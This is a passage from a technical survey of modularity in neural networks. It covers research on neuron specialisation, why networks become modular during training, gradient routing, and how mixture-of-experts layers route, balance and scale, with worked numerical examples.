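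*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) gives more support to the idea that single neurons have specific functions. It identifies "entity cells", neurons that respond to one person or place across many questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing an entity's cells made the model lose facts about that entity in particular, and activating just one was often enough to make the model recall facts about it. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other models tested. Entity cells also have a different role from the one Dai and colleagues proposed, because they give access to many facts about a subject and need not store any of them.

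Judging by its title, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. That conclusion is consistent with Shone and Dunlap's finding, from the previous section, that a model usually keeps a fact until many neurons have changed.

Neurons that respond most strongly to one language raise the same problem. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) describes an early report that switching off such neurons harmed the model's performance in that language, but also a 2026 study in which direct tests found almost no language-specific effect. As in the second section, what a neuron responds to is a poor guide to what the network needs it for.

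### Splitting a finished block into experts

The methods so far look for neurons that serve a chosen task. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the more general observation that most neurons are inactive most of the time. In T5-Large, a language model with 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the feed-forward neurons. Predicting which neurons will be inactive would let the model skip computing them.

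Suppose neurons 1 and 3 fire on some inputs, and neurons 2 and 4 on the rest. If we put 1 and 3 in one group and 2 and 4 in another, each input needs only one group. If we pair 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, every input needs both. MoEfication therefore groups neurons that tend to fire together into equal-sized experts. In T5-Large, this turns a block of 4,096 neurons into 128 experts of 32 neurons each. A small added network, the router, then learns to predict which experts will be most active on each input, and the model runs only those.

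The neurons keep their original weights, and running all the experts gives exactly the original output. Using only 10% to 30% of the feed-forward parameters preserved over 95% of the original performance. With 25% of them, the model needed half the total computation and ran twice as fast on a CPU, but only 1.2 times as fast on a GPU.

It is tempting to conclude that the experts were there all along. However, the paper also includes a control in which the groups are random. These are the scores for T5-Large when 20% of the neurons run:

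| Version | Classifying sentences | Classifying sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random groups | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Neurons that fire together | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

The model keeps 92% to 98% of its performance even when neurons are grouped at random. Most of the success therefore comes from having few neurons active at once and a router that can predict which groups contain them. Grouping neurons that fire together improves performance further, but by less. So the block does contain some groups of neurons that fire together, but good performance after the split does not show that it consists of separate specialists. Some experts were also generalists that ran on more than 80% of inputs, while others ran on fewer than 10%.

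Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, tested more directly whether the groups have distinct functions. They identified the neurons in T5 that best distinguished between word senses, between true and false factual statements, or between answers to various language tasks. They then counted the experts that contained clearly more of these neurons than expected by chance. For word senses, 34% of experts qualified, compared with 25% of random groups. The difference was larger for facts (21% compared with 6%) and for tasks (12% compared with under 1%). Neurons with similar functions therefore tend to fire together, but for each of the three functions, most experts had no clear concentration of the relevant neurons.

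Disturbing about 3% of the experts, chosen for their importance to four tasks, reduced the model's average accuracy to close to chance. This shows that the experts matter, but it is not a dissociation, because accuracy also fell on five tasks that were not used to choose them. The same researchers found that the ranking of experts by function had largely settled after about 15% of the training steps, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75%. Random groups of neurons settled more slowly than the experts, so averaging over many neurons does not fully explain why the experts settled earlier than individual neurons.

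Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, tested whether the split could help a model learn something new. They divided one or two late feed-forward blocks into experts, typically 64, and fine-tuned the model with only a quarter or half of them active. The router needed no training because it compared each input with the average incoming weights of each expert. The gains over ordinary fine-tuning were small. Average scores on eight language tasks rose from 84.35 to 85.09 for BERT-Large and from 84.61 to 85.45 for GPT2-XL. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-30B improved from 56.18 to 57.11. The Llama experiment was not repeated, so it is unclear how much of that gain was due to chance.

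Qiu and colleagues then found that splitting a model only after ordinary fine-tuning brought no benefit on average. Fine-tuning with the split and then merging the experts back into one block kept almost all of the gain. They suggest that the split blocks neurons that would otherwise interfere with learning the new task. The merged model is an ordinary dense model, which uses all its parameters on every input. In Salatiello's terms, it had architectural modules while learning the task and has at most emergent ones afterwards.

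## What makes a network become modular during training?

Ordinary training does not reward a network for dividing its work, so researchers have looked for other causes of modularity. Most of their experiments use very small networks, because researchers can train these many times and change one suspected cause at a time.

### Goals that change but share sub-problems

One explanation comes from simulated evolution, in which networks mutate randomly and the best ones reproduce. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved networks under modularly varying goals, which keep changing but always share the same sub-problems.

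In one example, a network receives a "retina" of eight pixels, where certain patterns in each half count as objects. Under one goal, the network has to answer yes if there is an object on both sides. Under another, an object on either side is enough. A network with a separate detector for each side can switch between these goals by changing only the last step, which combines the two answers. A network that mixes all eight pixels from the start has to change much more, so each switch favours networks with separate detectors.

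*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) reports that in earlier work, evolution towards a fixed goal produced non-modular networks that adapted slowly. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

The explanation requires goals that share sub-problems and change often enough. Clune and colleagues found that the effect weakened when the goals changed slowly, and nobody knows how many natural environments change in the right way. The explanation also applies poorly to most AI training, which shuffles its examples so that the network learns all its tasks at once.

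### A price on connections

Clune and colleagues proposed that modules could instead be a by-product of keeping connections short and few. They evolved networks for 25,000 generations on the retina task, with the fixed goal of detecting whether there was an object on both sides. In one set of 50 trials, selection depended only on how many of the 256 possible patterns a network classified correctly. In another 50, selection also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, but this cost counted in only a quarter of selection decisions.

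| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Newman's Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different groups | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| One neuron solves the left half and another the right | 0% of trials | 39% of trials |
| Correct answers by the median network | 98% | 100% |

A separate search found networks with perfect scores at every level of modularity, so selection for performance alone did not favour the modular ones. The perfect networks with the lowest connection cost, however, were modular. Networks evolved with a connection cost also adapted faster. When the goal changed from "both sides" to "either side", they typically needed 3 generations to solve it, compared with 65 for those evolved without the cost.

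But a connection cost can raise Q without producing a division of labour. Q also rose on a task that required combining information from all eight pixels and so had no separate halves. Even on the original task, the left and right inputs ended up in the same group in 44% of the trials with a connection cost.

The effect is less reliable in networks that learn by other methods. Béna and Goodman cite two later studies in which a connection cost alone did not produce clear modularity and researchers had to add another training technique. One was an early study of brain-inspired modular training, which gives neurons positions in space. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, a later experiment used the technique on recurrent networks that learned 20 cognitive tasks. Neurons with the same function ended up close together, whereas without spatial constraints they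 could be at opposite ends of the network. Since similar networks had already developed functional groups without such constraints, wiring cost may affect where a module forms more than whether it forms.

The results of simulated evolution also depend on how the networks mutate. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) compared mutation rules in simulations that used neither changing goals nor connection costs. The commonly used rule, which adds a random number to a connection's strength, produced modules only in special situations. A simulation can therefore fail to produce modules because of its mutation rule, even if the task is suitable.

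### Competition between neighbours

Modules can also form without any task. MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes a model of grid cells by Khona, Chandra and Fiete, published in *Nature* in February 2025. Grid cells are neurons that fire in a repeating triangular pattern as an animal moves. They form distinct modules that map space at different scales, even though many of their properties vary smoothly across their brain region.

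The model, called peak selection, combines a smooth gradient with competition between neighbouring cells. In a simplified example, the competition allows only patterns that repeat every 30, 42 or 60 centimetres, while the gradient favours a distance that rises smoothly from 30 to 60. Each patch of cells settles on the allowed distance that best matches the one favoured at its location. The distance therefore jumps twice, which creates three modules with sharp boundaries. In the full model, enlarging the system stretches the modules but does not add more.

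This shows that sharp boundaries don't require a detailed blueprint. But peak selection is a model of brains and ecosystems, and its modules differ in scale rather than function. It is unlikely to explain the modules in a language model's feed-forward layers, because neurons within a layer have no positions, and so have no neighbours to compete with or gradient to follow.

### Sparsity in a network that learns arithmetic

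In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested a penalty on connections in networks trained by gradient descent. Their main network received two seven-digit binary numbers, *a* and *b*, and had to calculate five things at once: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). It had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and a separate set of outputs for each calculation, but no other built-in division between the calculations.

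Shi and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalizes the absolute size of the weights. This tends to remove weak connections, whereas a penalty on squared weights mostly shrinks them. For example, reducing a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the absolute penalty by 0.01 but the squared penalty by only 0.0003.

To find the part of the trained network that served each rule, they followed three steps:

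1. Set one weight to zero, measure how much each rule's output changes, and restore the weight. Repeat this for every weight.
2. For each rule, select the quarter of the weights in each layer with the largest effects, leaving out any with practically no effect.
3. Set all the other weights to zero together, and test the remaining subnetwork on all five rules.

One weight can belong to the subnetworks for several rules. Without the penalty, each subnetwork contained about a quarter of the weights, a share set by the cut-off, and applied its own rule imperfectly. With a penalty of strength 5, the subnetworks were much smaller and almost as accurate on their own rules as the full network. Penalising squared weights at the same strength gave larger, less accurate subnetworks.

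Shi and colleagues also scored how concentrated the selected weights' importance was on single rules. After 5,000 passes through the training data, the median score for the deepest hidden weights was 0.277 without the penalty, 0.481 at strength 1 and 0.883 at strength 5. Doubling the strength to 10 did not raise the score further (0.874). The weights into the first hidden layer stayed much less specialised at every strength.

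Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers compute features that several rules need, while later layers make the rules easier to separate. Having separate outputs for each rule probably contributes too, because a neuron in the last hidden layer becomes specialised once it keeps connections to only one rule's outputs, while an early neuron can still influence all the rules through later layers.

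The subnetworks are less separate than one might expect from the score of 0.883. Shi and colleagues also trained networks with extra emphasis on one rule at a time. When the emphasis was on *ab* or *a*(*a* + *b*), each subnetwork's accuracy, as a share of the full network's, was only 16 to 19 percentage points higher on its own rule than on the others. The gap was much smaller when the emphasis was on either square. Accuracy here is the share of binary digits that are right, so even guessing would score well above zero, which limits how large the gap can be.

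The last test was to rebuild *a*(*a* + *b*) from the subnetworks for simpler rules without retraining them. In one version, the addition subnetwork computed *a* + *b*, and the multiplication subnetwork multiplied the result by *a*. In the other, separate subnetworks computed *a*² and *ab*, and the addition subnetwork added them. For the example above, the first version calculates 3 × 5 and the second calculates 9 + 6. At strengths 5 and 10, both versions did at least as well as the full network on that rule.

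So the subnetworks preserve their calculations well enough to be chained together. But the researchers converted each intermediate result into clean binary digits and fed it back through the ordinary inputs, so the test doesn't show that the network itself combines these parts. Recombination also worked without the penalty, although the subnetworks were much larger.

The specialisation also appeared with logic rules, with digit images and in a tiny transformer, but all these networks are small. The main one has about 195,000 weights, and its designers had already divided the work into five labelled tasks.

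### Limited resources and forced competition

In Béna and Goodman's two-digit network, dividing the wiring made the two groups of neurons specialise strongly only when the division was almost complete. The researchers then varied the other conditions.

The groups specialised only when the data were separable. When the two digits were often the same, knowing one helped to predict the other, and the groups did not specialise. They specialised more strongly when they had to recognise letters from two different sets.

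Capacity mattered most when both groups received both images. Each group could then do the whole task alone if it had enough neurons. The groups specialised when they were too small to identify both digits. They also specialised more when each had to pass its output through a narrow bottleneck, which left less room for information about the other digit.

Even then, specialisation changed during a calculation. It dropped as soon as well-connected groups began to exchange information, and if the images were noisy, it kept falling as they exchanged more.

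*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (August 2026) forces groups of neurons to compete. The main experiment uses photographs from the 100 classes of ImageNet-100 and divides one layer of 512 neurons into four groups. For each image, the group with the strongest activity stays on and the others output zero. Two extra loss terms, neither of which uses the class labels, encourage a clear winner for each image and roughly equal use of the groups overall.

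Accuracy was 57.84%, compared with 58.77% for an ordinary network. The information that the winning group carried about the class rose from 0.036 to 0.649, where the maximum for four groups is about 1.39. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. A penalty that favored connections within groups raised the information only to 0.049.

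The ablation results are weaker. The researchers assigned each class to the group that handled it most often, then disabled each group in turn. These are the losses in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Layer and training | Group's own classes | Other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer, ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Second layer, competition | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Third layer, ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |
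| Third layer, competition | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |

The accuracy and information figures above come from the second layer. There, competition hardly changed the difference between the damage to a group's own classes and the damage to other classes. The ratio between them changed more, from about 1.5 to 1 without competition to 2 to 1 with it. Competition clearly made the groups more necessary for their own classes only in the third layer, which is consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that later layers specialise more readily.

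The groups worked well separately only if they were forced to run alone during training. When the researchers kept the two extra loss terms but left all the groups active during training, the groups still developed recognisable preferences. However, each performed poorly on its own because it had come to depend on the others.

### Weight-sparse language models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI imposed sparsity directly on transformer language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

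Researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, holding everything outside the circuit at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary code.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks.
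2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second signal to the current position, and the model predicts the matching mark.

The circuit's neurons and attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and long lists also caused mistakes in similarly capable dense models.

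Removing a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the circuit's task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. But the circuits sometimes overlap. Especially in harder tasks, many concepts are still spread over parts that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can also be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

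Weight-sparse models have clearer circuits, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep the circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They conclude that this kind of sparsity is unlikely ever to produce a leading model.

### Deciding where a network learns

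Gradient routing lets developers choose which part of a network learns something. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, run the whole network as usual but block some gradients depending on the training example. If an example is assigned to part A, part B still helps produce the output but does not learn from the error.

In their simplest test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. They sent the gradients for digits 0 to 4 to the first half of these numbers and those for 5 to 9 to the second half. A new decoder given only the second half reconstructed 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. They had also added a sparsity penalty to encourage the halves to specialise.

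Cloud and colleagues directed learning about the token "California" to a single position in the residual stream of a language model with 303 million parameters. Related tokens, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that position, although the researchers had not directed learning about them there. They call this effect absorption. Once a region contains a useful feature, the model uses it on related examples too, so learning the feature elsewhere becomes less necessary.

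Absorption is useful when labels are incomplete. In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove stories about forests and trees from what a small model had learned. When they labelled only some of those stories, filtering out the labelled ones left the rest in the training data. Using gradient routing and then deleting the chosen region removed more of the ability than filtering did, but also made the model worse at other stories. A method that kept the two kinds of story in separate modules, with only one running at a time, did not show absorption.

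In the largest test, which used a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general web text, so the region was not separable at that point. Brief retraining on general text repaired most of the damage. After further training on two hazardous examples, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and only 0.03 above it on general text.

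Gradient routing can also waste much of the training. In a test on Wikipedia, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that a model trained with the original method finished with roughly the loss that a model trained on filtered data reached 20% of the way through its training. The paper proposes a variant that better balances removing knowledge of biology with keeping other knowledge.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds small modules beside each feed-forward part of a transformer. Labels on the training data determine which modules run and learn, so one model can offer different sets of abilities. Switching on extra modules at random too often during training can harm the model's general performance.

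These methods don't fit neatly into Salatiello's table. The added modules are architectural, but Cloud and colleagues' digit network had no special architecture. Its designers chose where to divide it, and only the training procedure enforced that division.

### One cause or several?

Several of these explanations are versions of the same one, that scarce connections make a network modular. Clune and colleagues made connections scarce with a connection cost, Shi and colleagues with a penalty, Gao and colleagues with a limit on nonzero weights, and Béna and Goodman by removing connections between groups.

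The task and the data also have to make a division useful, because scarce connections are not enough by themselves. Scarce connections can raise Q even when a task has no separate parts, and the penalty on connections between groups had almost no effect on specialisation in ImageNet-100. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a division is useful in networks that keep activity low and never negative. As the title indicates, these conditions depend on the range of the data, not on whether the variables are statistically independent.

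Changing goals seem to be a different cause of modularity, because they favour networks that can adapt quickly, even when connections have no cost. Clune and colleagues got higher modularity by combining changing goals with a connection cost than by using either alone. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* finds that, in simulated gene networks, sparse connections strengthen the modularity that other mechanisms produce. Random disturbances to a network's starting state have a similar effect.

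None of this fully explains the specialised neurons in large language models, whose developers did not train them to be modular. Their training usually includes weight decay, which works much like a penalty on squared weights. But Shi and colleagues found that this was the less effective kind of penalty, and Filan and colleagues found that penalties on large weights had inconsistent effects.

A more promising explanation is that language models have to respond differently to similar inputs, depending on the context. Johnston and Fusi (2026) found in *When and why modular representations emerge* that tasks with this requirement can produce modules without any constraint on wiring, sometimes as separate subspaces rather than separate neurons. But in their networks, specialised groups of neurons formed only when the input was low-dimensional, meaning that it varied in a few independent ways.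 Language as a whole is not low-dimensional, although the input to a particular layer or task might be.

Limited capacity may also contribute. Even a very large model has far more to learn than it can store, which could favour specialisation as it did in Béna and Goodman's smallest groups. To test this, researchers could train otherwise identical language models at several sizes and repeat the ablations from the previous section on each. If limited capacity contributes, the smaller models should be more specialised, provided they can do the tasks at all.

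## How does a mixture-of-experts layer work, and what does it cost?

Designers divide a mixture-of-experts model into parts before training. They replace the feed-forward part of a transformer layer with a set of parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and add a router that picks a few of them for each token. The experts share one design but start with different random weights, and each learns what to do during training. The main attraction is that the model needs little computation for its size, because it stores far more parameters than it uses on any one token.

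### One token, four experts

A token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers, x, from the residual stream. The router has one row of weights for each expert. It multiplies x by that row, number by number, and adds up the products to get the expert's score, h. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(hᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(hⱼ)

The layer runs only the k experts with the largest shares. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer's output is a weighted sum over the chosen experts:

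y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x)

The token then continues up the residual stream as x + y. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) gives these formulas for the standard layer. Many models also rescale the chosen shares so they add up to 1.

Here is a layer with four experts and k = 2, for a token whose stream holds just two numbers, x = (1, 2):

| Expert | Router weights | Score | Share | Rescaled share | Expert's output |
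|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 | (−2, 2) |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.09 | – | does not run |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.03 | – | does not run |

The layer adds 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (−2, 2) = (2.38, 0.54) to the token's vector, which becomes (3.38, 2.54). In Salatiello's formula, the router is r and the weighted sum is g.

Every layer has its own router, which chooses experts separately for each token. An expert is therefore a piece of one layer, and a model may use hundreds of different experts to process a single sentence.

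### How much the layer saves

For example, a layer might have a model width of 2,048 (the length of each token's list) and an expert width of 1,024 (the number of neurons in each expert). An expert usually has three weight matrices, two that read from the stream and one that writes back to it, so each expert in this layer has 3 × 2,048 × 1,024 parameters, or about 6.3 million. With 128 experts, the layer stores about 805 million expert parameters. If eight experts are active for each token, the layer uses about 50 million of these parameters per token, or one sixteenth. The router adds only about 0.26 million parameters.

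The saving for a whole model is smaller, because attention and a few other parts run on every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion, or 5.5%, are active for each token (DeepSeek, 2024). Going by the layer sizes in the technical report, the experts the router can choose from hold about 654 billion of the total. Each token uses only 3% of these experts, which hold about 20 billion of the active parameters.

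The idle parameters improve the model. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model on the same 130 billion tokens. Both had 1 billion active parameters, but the mixture-of-experts model had 14 billion in total. It scored 37.5 on the MMLU exam against the dense model's 33.0, and 51.0 against 41.5 on a set of question-answering tasks.

### How training adjusts a yes-or-no choice

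As the first section explained, hard routers are difficult to train because a slight change in a score usually doesn't change the selection. Mixture-of-experts layers get around this by weighting the selected experts' outputs. In the example above, the layer multiplies expert 1's output by 0.73. If slightly more of that output would have lowered the loss, gradient descent raises the expert's score, and the router becomes more likely to select it for similar tokens. The output still jumps when one expert overtakes another, but Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues had not found this to be a problem in practice when they wrote *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017).

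Shazeer's team thought a router had to select at least two experts to learn anything. That was true of their own layer, which applied softmax after the selection, so a single selected expert would always have had a weight of exactly 1, leaving nothing to adjust. Fedus and colleagues applied softmax to all the experts first, so a single selected expert has a weight such as 0.64, which can rise or fall. Their fastest model with one expert per token reached a set level of quality in 63 hours, compared with 69 hours for the fastest with two.

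The gradient carries no information about how well the other experts would have done, because they did not run. Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the scores, so that an expert with a slightly lower score is occasionally chosen. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) uses noise only to draw up a shortlist of experts for each token, so that an expert with a very low score can't be chosen by chance.

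### Why routers collapse, and how to balance them

The same feedback can leave most experts unused. Shazeer and colleagues observed that their router tended to settle on the same few experts. Those experts received more training and improved, so the router sent them even more tokens.

The usual remedy is to add a balancing term to the loss:

n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average share that the router gives it. If tokens and shares are spread evenly across four experts, with one expert per token, the term is 4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If one expert takes every token with a share of 1, the term is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. If one expert has 70% of the tokens and shares and the others have 10% each, it is about 2.1. Gradient descent can't adjust f, which comes from counting tokens, but it can adjust P. The more tokens an expert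 receives, the harder the term pushes its share down. Fedus and colleagues multiplied the term by 0.01 to keep it from overwhelming the main prediction task.

A value close to 1 does not guarantee balance. If the router gave the four experts shares of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 for every token, it would always choose the first expert, yet the term would be only 1.04. But a small change in those shares would be enough to make the router choose a different expert.

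Uneven use also wastes hardware. In the Switch Transformer, each expert has a fixed capacity, which is an equal share of the tokens plus a margin. With 800 tokens, four experts and a margin of 25%, each expert can process 250 tokens. If the router sends 300 to one expert, 50 of them skip the layer and continue unchanged along the residual stream. With the balancing term, this typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

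The balancing term can steer a token away from the best expert just because that expert is overloaded. DeepSeek-V3 therefore does most of its balancing outside the loss. Each expert has an adjustable bias that affects which experts the router selects but not how the layer weights their outputs. After each training step, the system lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount.

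For example, suppose four experts have scores of 0.80, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.20, and the router selects two. (DeepSeek-V3 scores each expert separately between 0 and 1 instead of using softmax.) Without biases, the router would select the first two. If the second expert has a bias of −0.08 and the third has +0.02, their selection scores become 0.52 and 0.57, so the third replaces the second. The weights still come from the original scores, so the first expert gets 0.80/1.35 = 0.59 and the third gets 0.55/1.35 = 0.41.

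DeepSeek calls this method "auxiliary-loss-free", although it keeps a very weak balancing loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. Sarkar and colleagues started from the same method but had to modify it to make training stable. Besides using the shortlist, they fixed the length of each expert's vector of router weights, so that an expert can't gain an advantage only because its weights have grown.

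Wang and colleagues point out that balancing expert use over only a few documents at a time encourages each document's tokens to spread across many experts. If the balancing covers many documents, one document can rely on a few experts as long as other documents use the rest.

### Shared experts and smaller experts

DeepSeek-V3 differs from the basic layer in two other ways. One is that it has a shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router selects. The shared expert is meant to learn what is useful for all tokens, so that the other experts don't each have to learn it. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Wang and colleagues list a shared expert among the improvements they made to an earlier design, while Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, saw no meaningful change in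 preliminary tests. By Pfeiffer and colleagues' narrower definition from the first section, a shared expert isn't a module, since every input uses it.

The other feature is a large number of small experts. With eight experts and two active, the router can choose among 28 pairs. Splitting each expert into four and activating eight of the 32 raises that to about 10.5 million combinations, while the layer stores and uses the same number of parameters. Sarkar and colleagues compared experts of different sizes in otherwise matched models. The loss fell as the experts shrank to a quarter of the width of an ordinary feed-forward block, then levelled off or rose slightly at an eighth.

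### From a vowel task to DeepSeek-V3

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) introduced the idea as a way to train several separate networks, each of which learns to handle some of the cases. The mixture was the whole model rather than a layer within one. When trained to tell vowels apart, it divided the problem into parts that very simple networks could solve.

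Shazeer and colleagues put a mixture of experts inside a recurrent language model and selected experts separately for each word. Their models had up to 137 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, than ordinary models that used about the same computation per word. Fedus and colleagues simplified the method for transformers and scaled it to over a trillion parameters. Their smaller models trained up to seven times as fast as comparable dense ones with the same computing resources.

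DeepSeek-V3 followed in December 2024. It has experts in 58 of its 61 layers. Each of those 58 layers has one shared expert and 256 others, of which eight run on each token. In August 2025, Nakamura and colleagues described mixture-of-experts models as standard among the most advanced systems, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 as examples. Some developers now put both the total and active parameter counts in a model's name. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open model whose neurons Goodfire's researchers studied, has about 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones.

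### Memory, communication and instability

An idle expert needs no computation, but it still takes up memory because the next token may be routed to it. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes of memory, though the computation for each token is closer to that of a 37-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's service uses at least 32 GPUs to process prompts and at least 320 to generate answers. In the larger group, each GPU holds one expert per layer, and 64 of the GPUs hold the shared expert and spare copies of busy experts. This arrangement is designed to serve many users quickly, but the model can run on less hardware at lower speed.

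Deleting the experts that a task seems not to need can lower performance. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of a standard model's experts most relevant to each exam subject, scores fell by about 10 percentage points. When they kept only an eighth, scores fell by about 15 points.

A mixture-of-experts layer also requires communication between GPUs. The experts are usually spread over many GPUs, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back at every layer. In DeepSeek-V3's training, this would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek hid most of the delay by computing on one batch of data while another was in transit, and by sending each token to at most four groups of eight GPUs. Even so, communication occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU.

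Dividing tokens among many experts also makes computation less efficient. If each token uses eight of 256 experts, a batch of 1,024 tokens gives each expert only 32 on average, and a GPU has to load an expert's weights whether the expert processes 32 tokens or thousands. Shazeer and colleagues called this the shrinking batch problem. They addressed it by combining tokens from many devices before sending them to the experts.

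Routing can also make training unstable, since a tiny change in a score can send a token to a different expert. When Fedus and colleagues trained a model entirely with 16-bit numbers, which are faster but less precise than 32-bit ones, training broke down. Using 32-bit numbers only inside the router fixed this without losing any of the extra speed. Instability now seems to add engineering work rather than prevent training. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint while training DeepSeek-V3.

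### How sparse should a model be?

Sparsity here means the share of experts idle on each token. To compare designs fairly, researchers usually fix the training computation, which they estimate as 6 × active parameters × training tokens. A budget of 6 × 10²⁰ operations can train 1 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens, or half a billion on 200 billion tokens. A sparser model can therefore store more parameters and train on more text for the same computation.

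Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found that the loss kept falling as sparsity rose, at every budget they tested. The best models had more total parameters and fewer active ones. The result changes if the total number of parameters is fixed, for example by a limit on memory. More sparsity then just means less computation per token, and the best level lies somewhere in the middle. They summarised their results in a scaling law:

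L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

L is the loss, N the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and S the sparsity. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to their results. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The third and fourth are penalties that rise as the active share, 1 − S, approaches zero. Because the fourth also shrinks as N grows, larger models can be sparser for the same penalty.

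Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon fit a similar law to models with up to 79 billion total parameters. Within the range they tested, the sparsest model again had the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. But companies pay for time on a cluster, and sparse models use that time less efficiently. The team estimated that on 512 GPUs, the sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per operation as the least sparse one, and the smallest experts took 2.66 times as long as the largest.

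They then looked for the best design that 32 GPUs could train in five days. When they counted only computation, the best design left 98.5% of the parameters idle, the highest share their data covered. When they included the delays, a less sparse design was better, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower. They report that real training runs with models of up to 250 billion parameters confirmed this change in ranking. The best sparsity therefore depends partly on the hardware, and faster connections between GPUs should make sparser models more attractive.

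*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) finds that models can be too sparse as well as too dense, even without these delays, and that about seven active experts is best in typical settings. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that the best split of computation between experts and attention shifts with scale, and shifts faster in less sparse models. A scaling law that varies sparsity but keeps this split fixed could therefore predict the wrong sparsity for a large model.

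### Do extra experts help memory more than reasoning?

A lower loss doesn't improve all abilities equally. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mixture of Parrots* that extra experts mainly help a model memorise.

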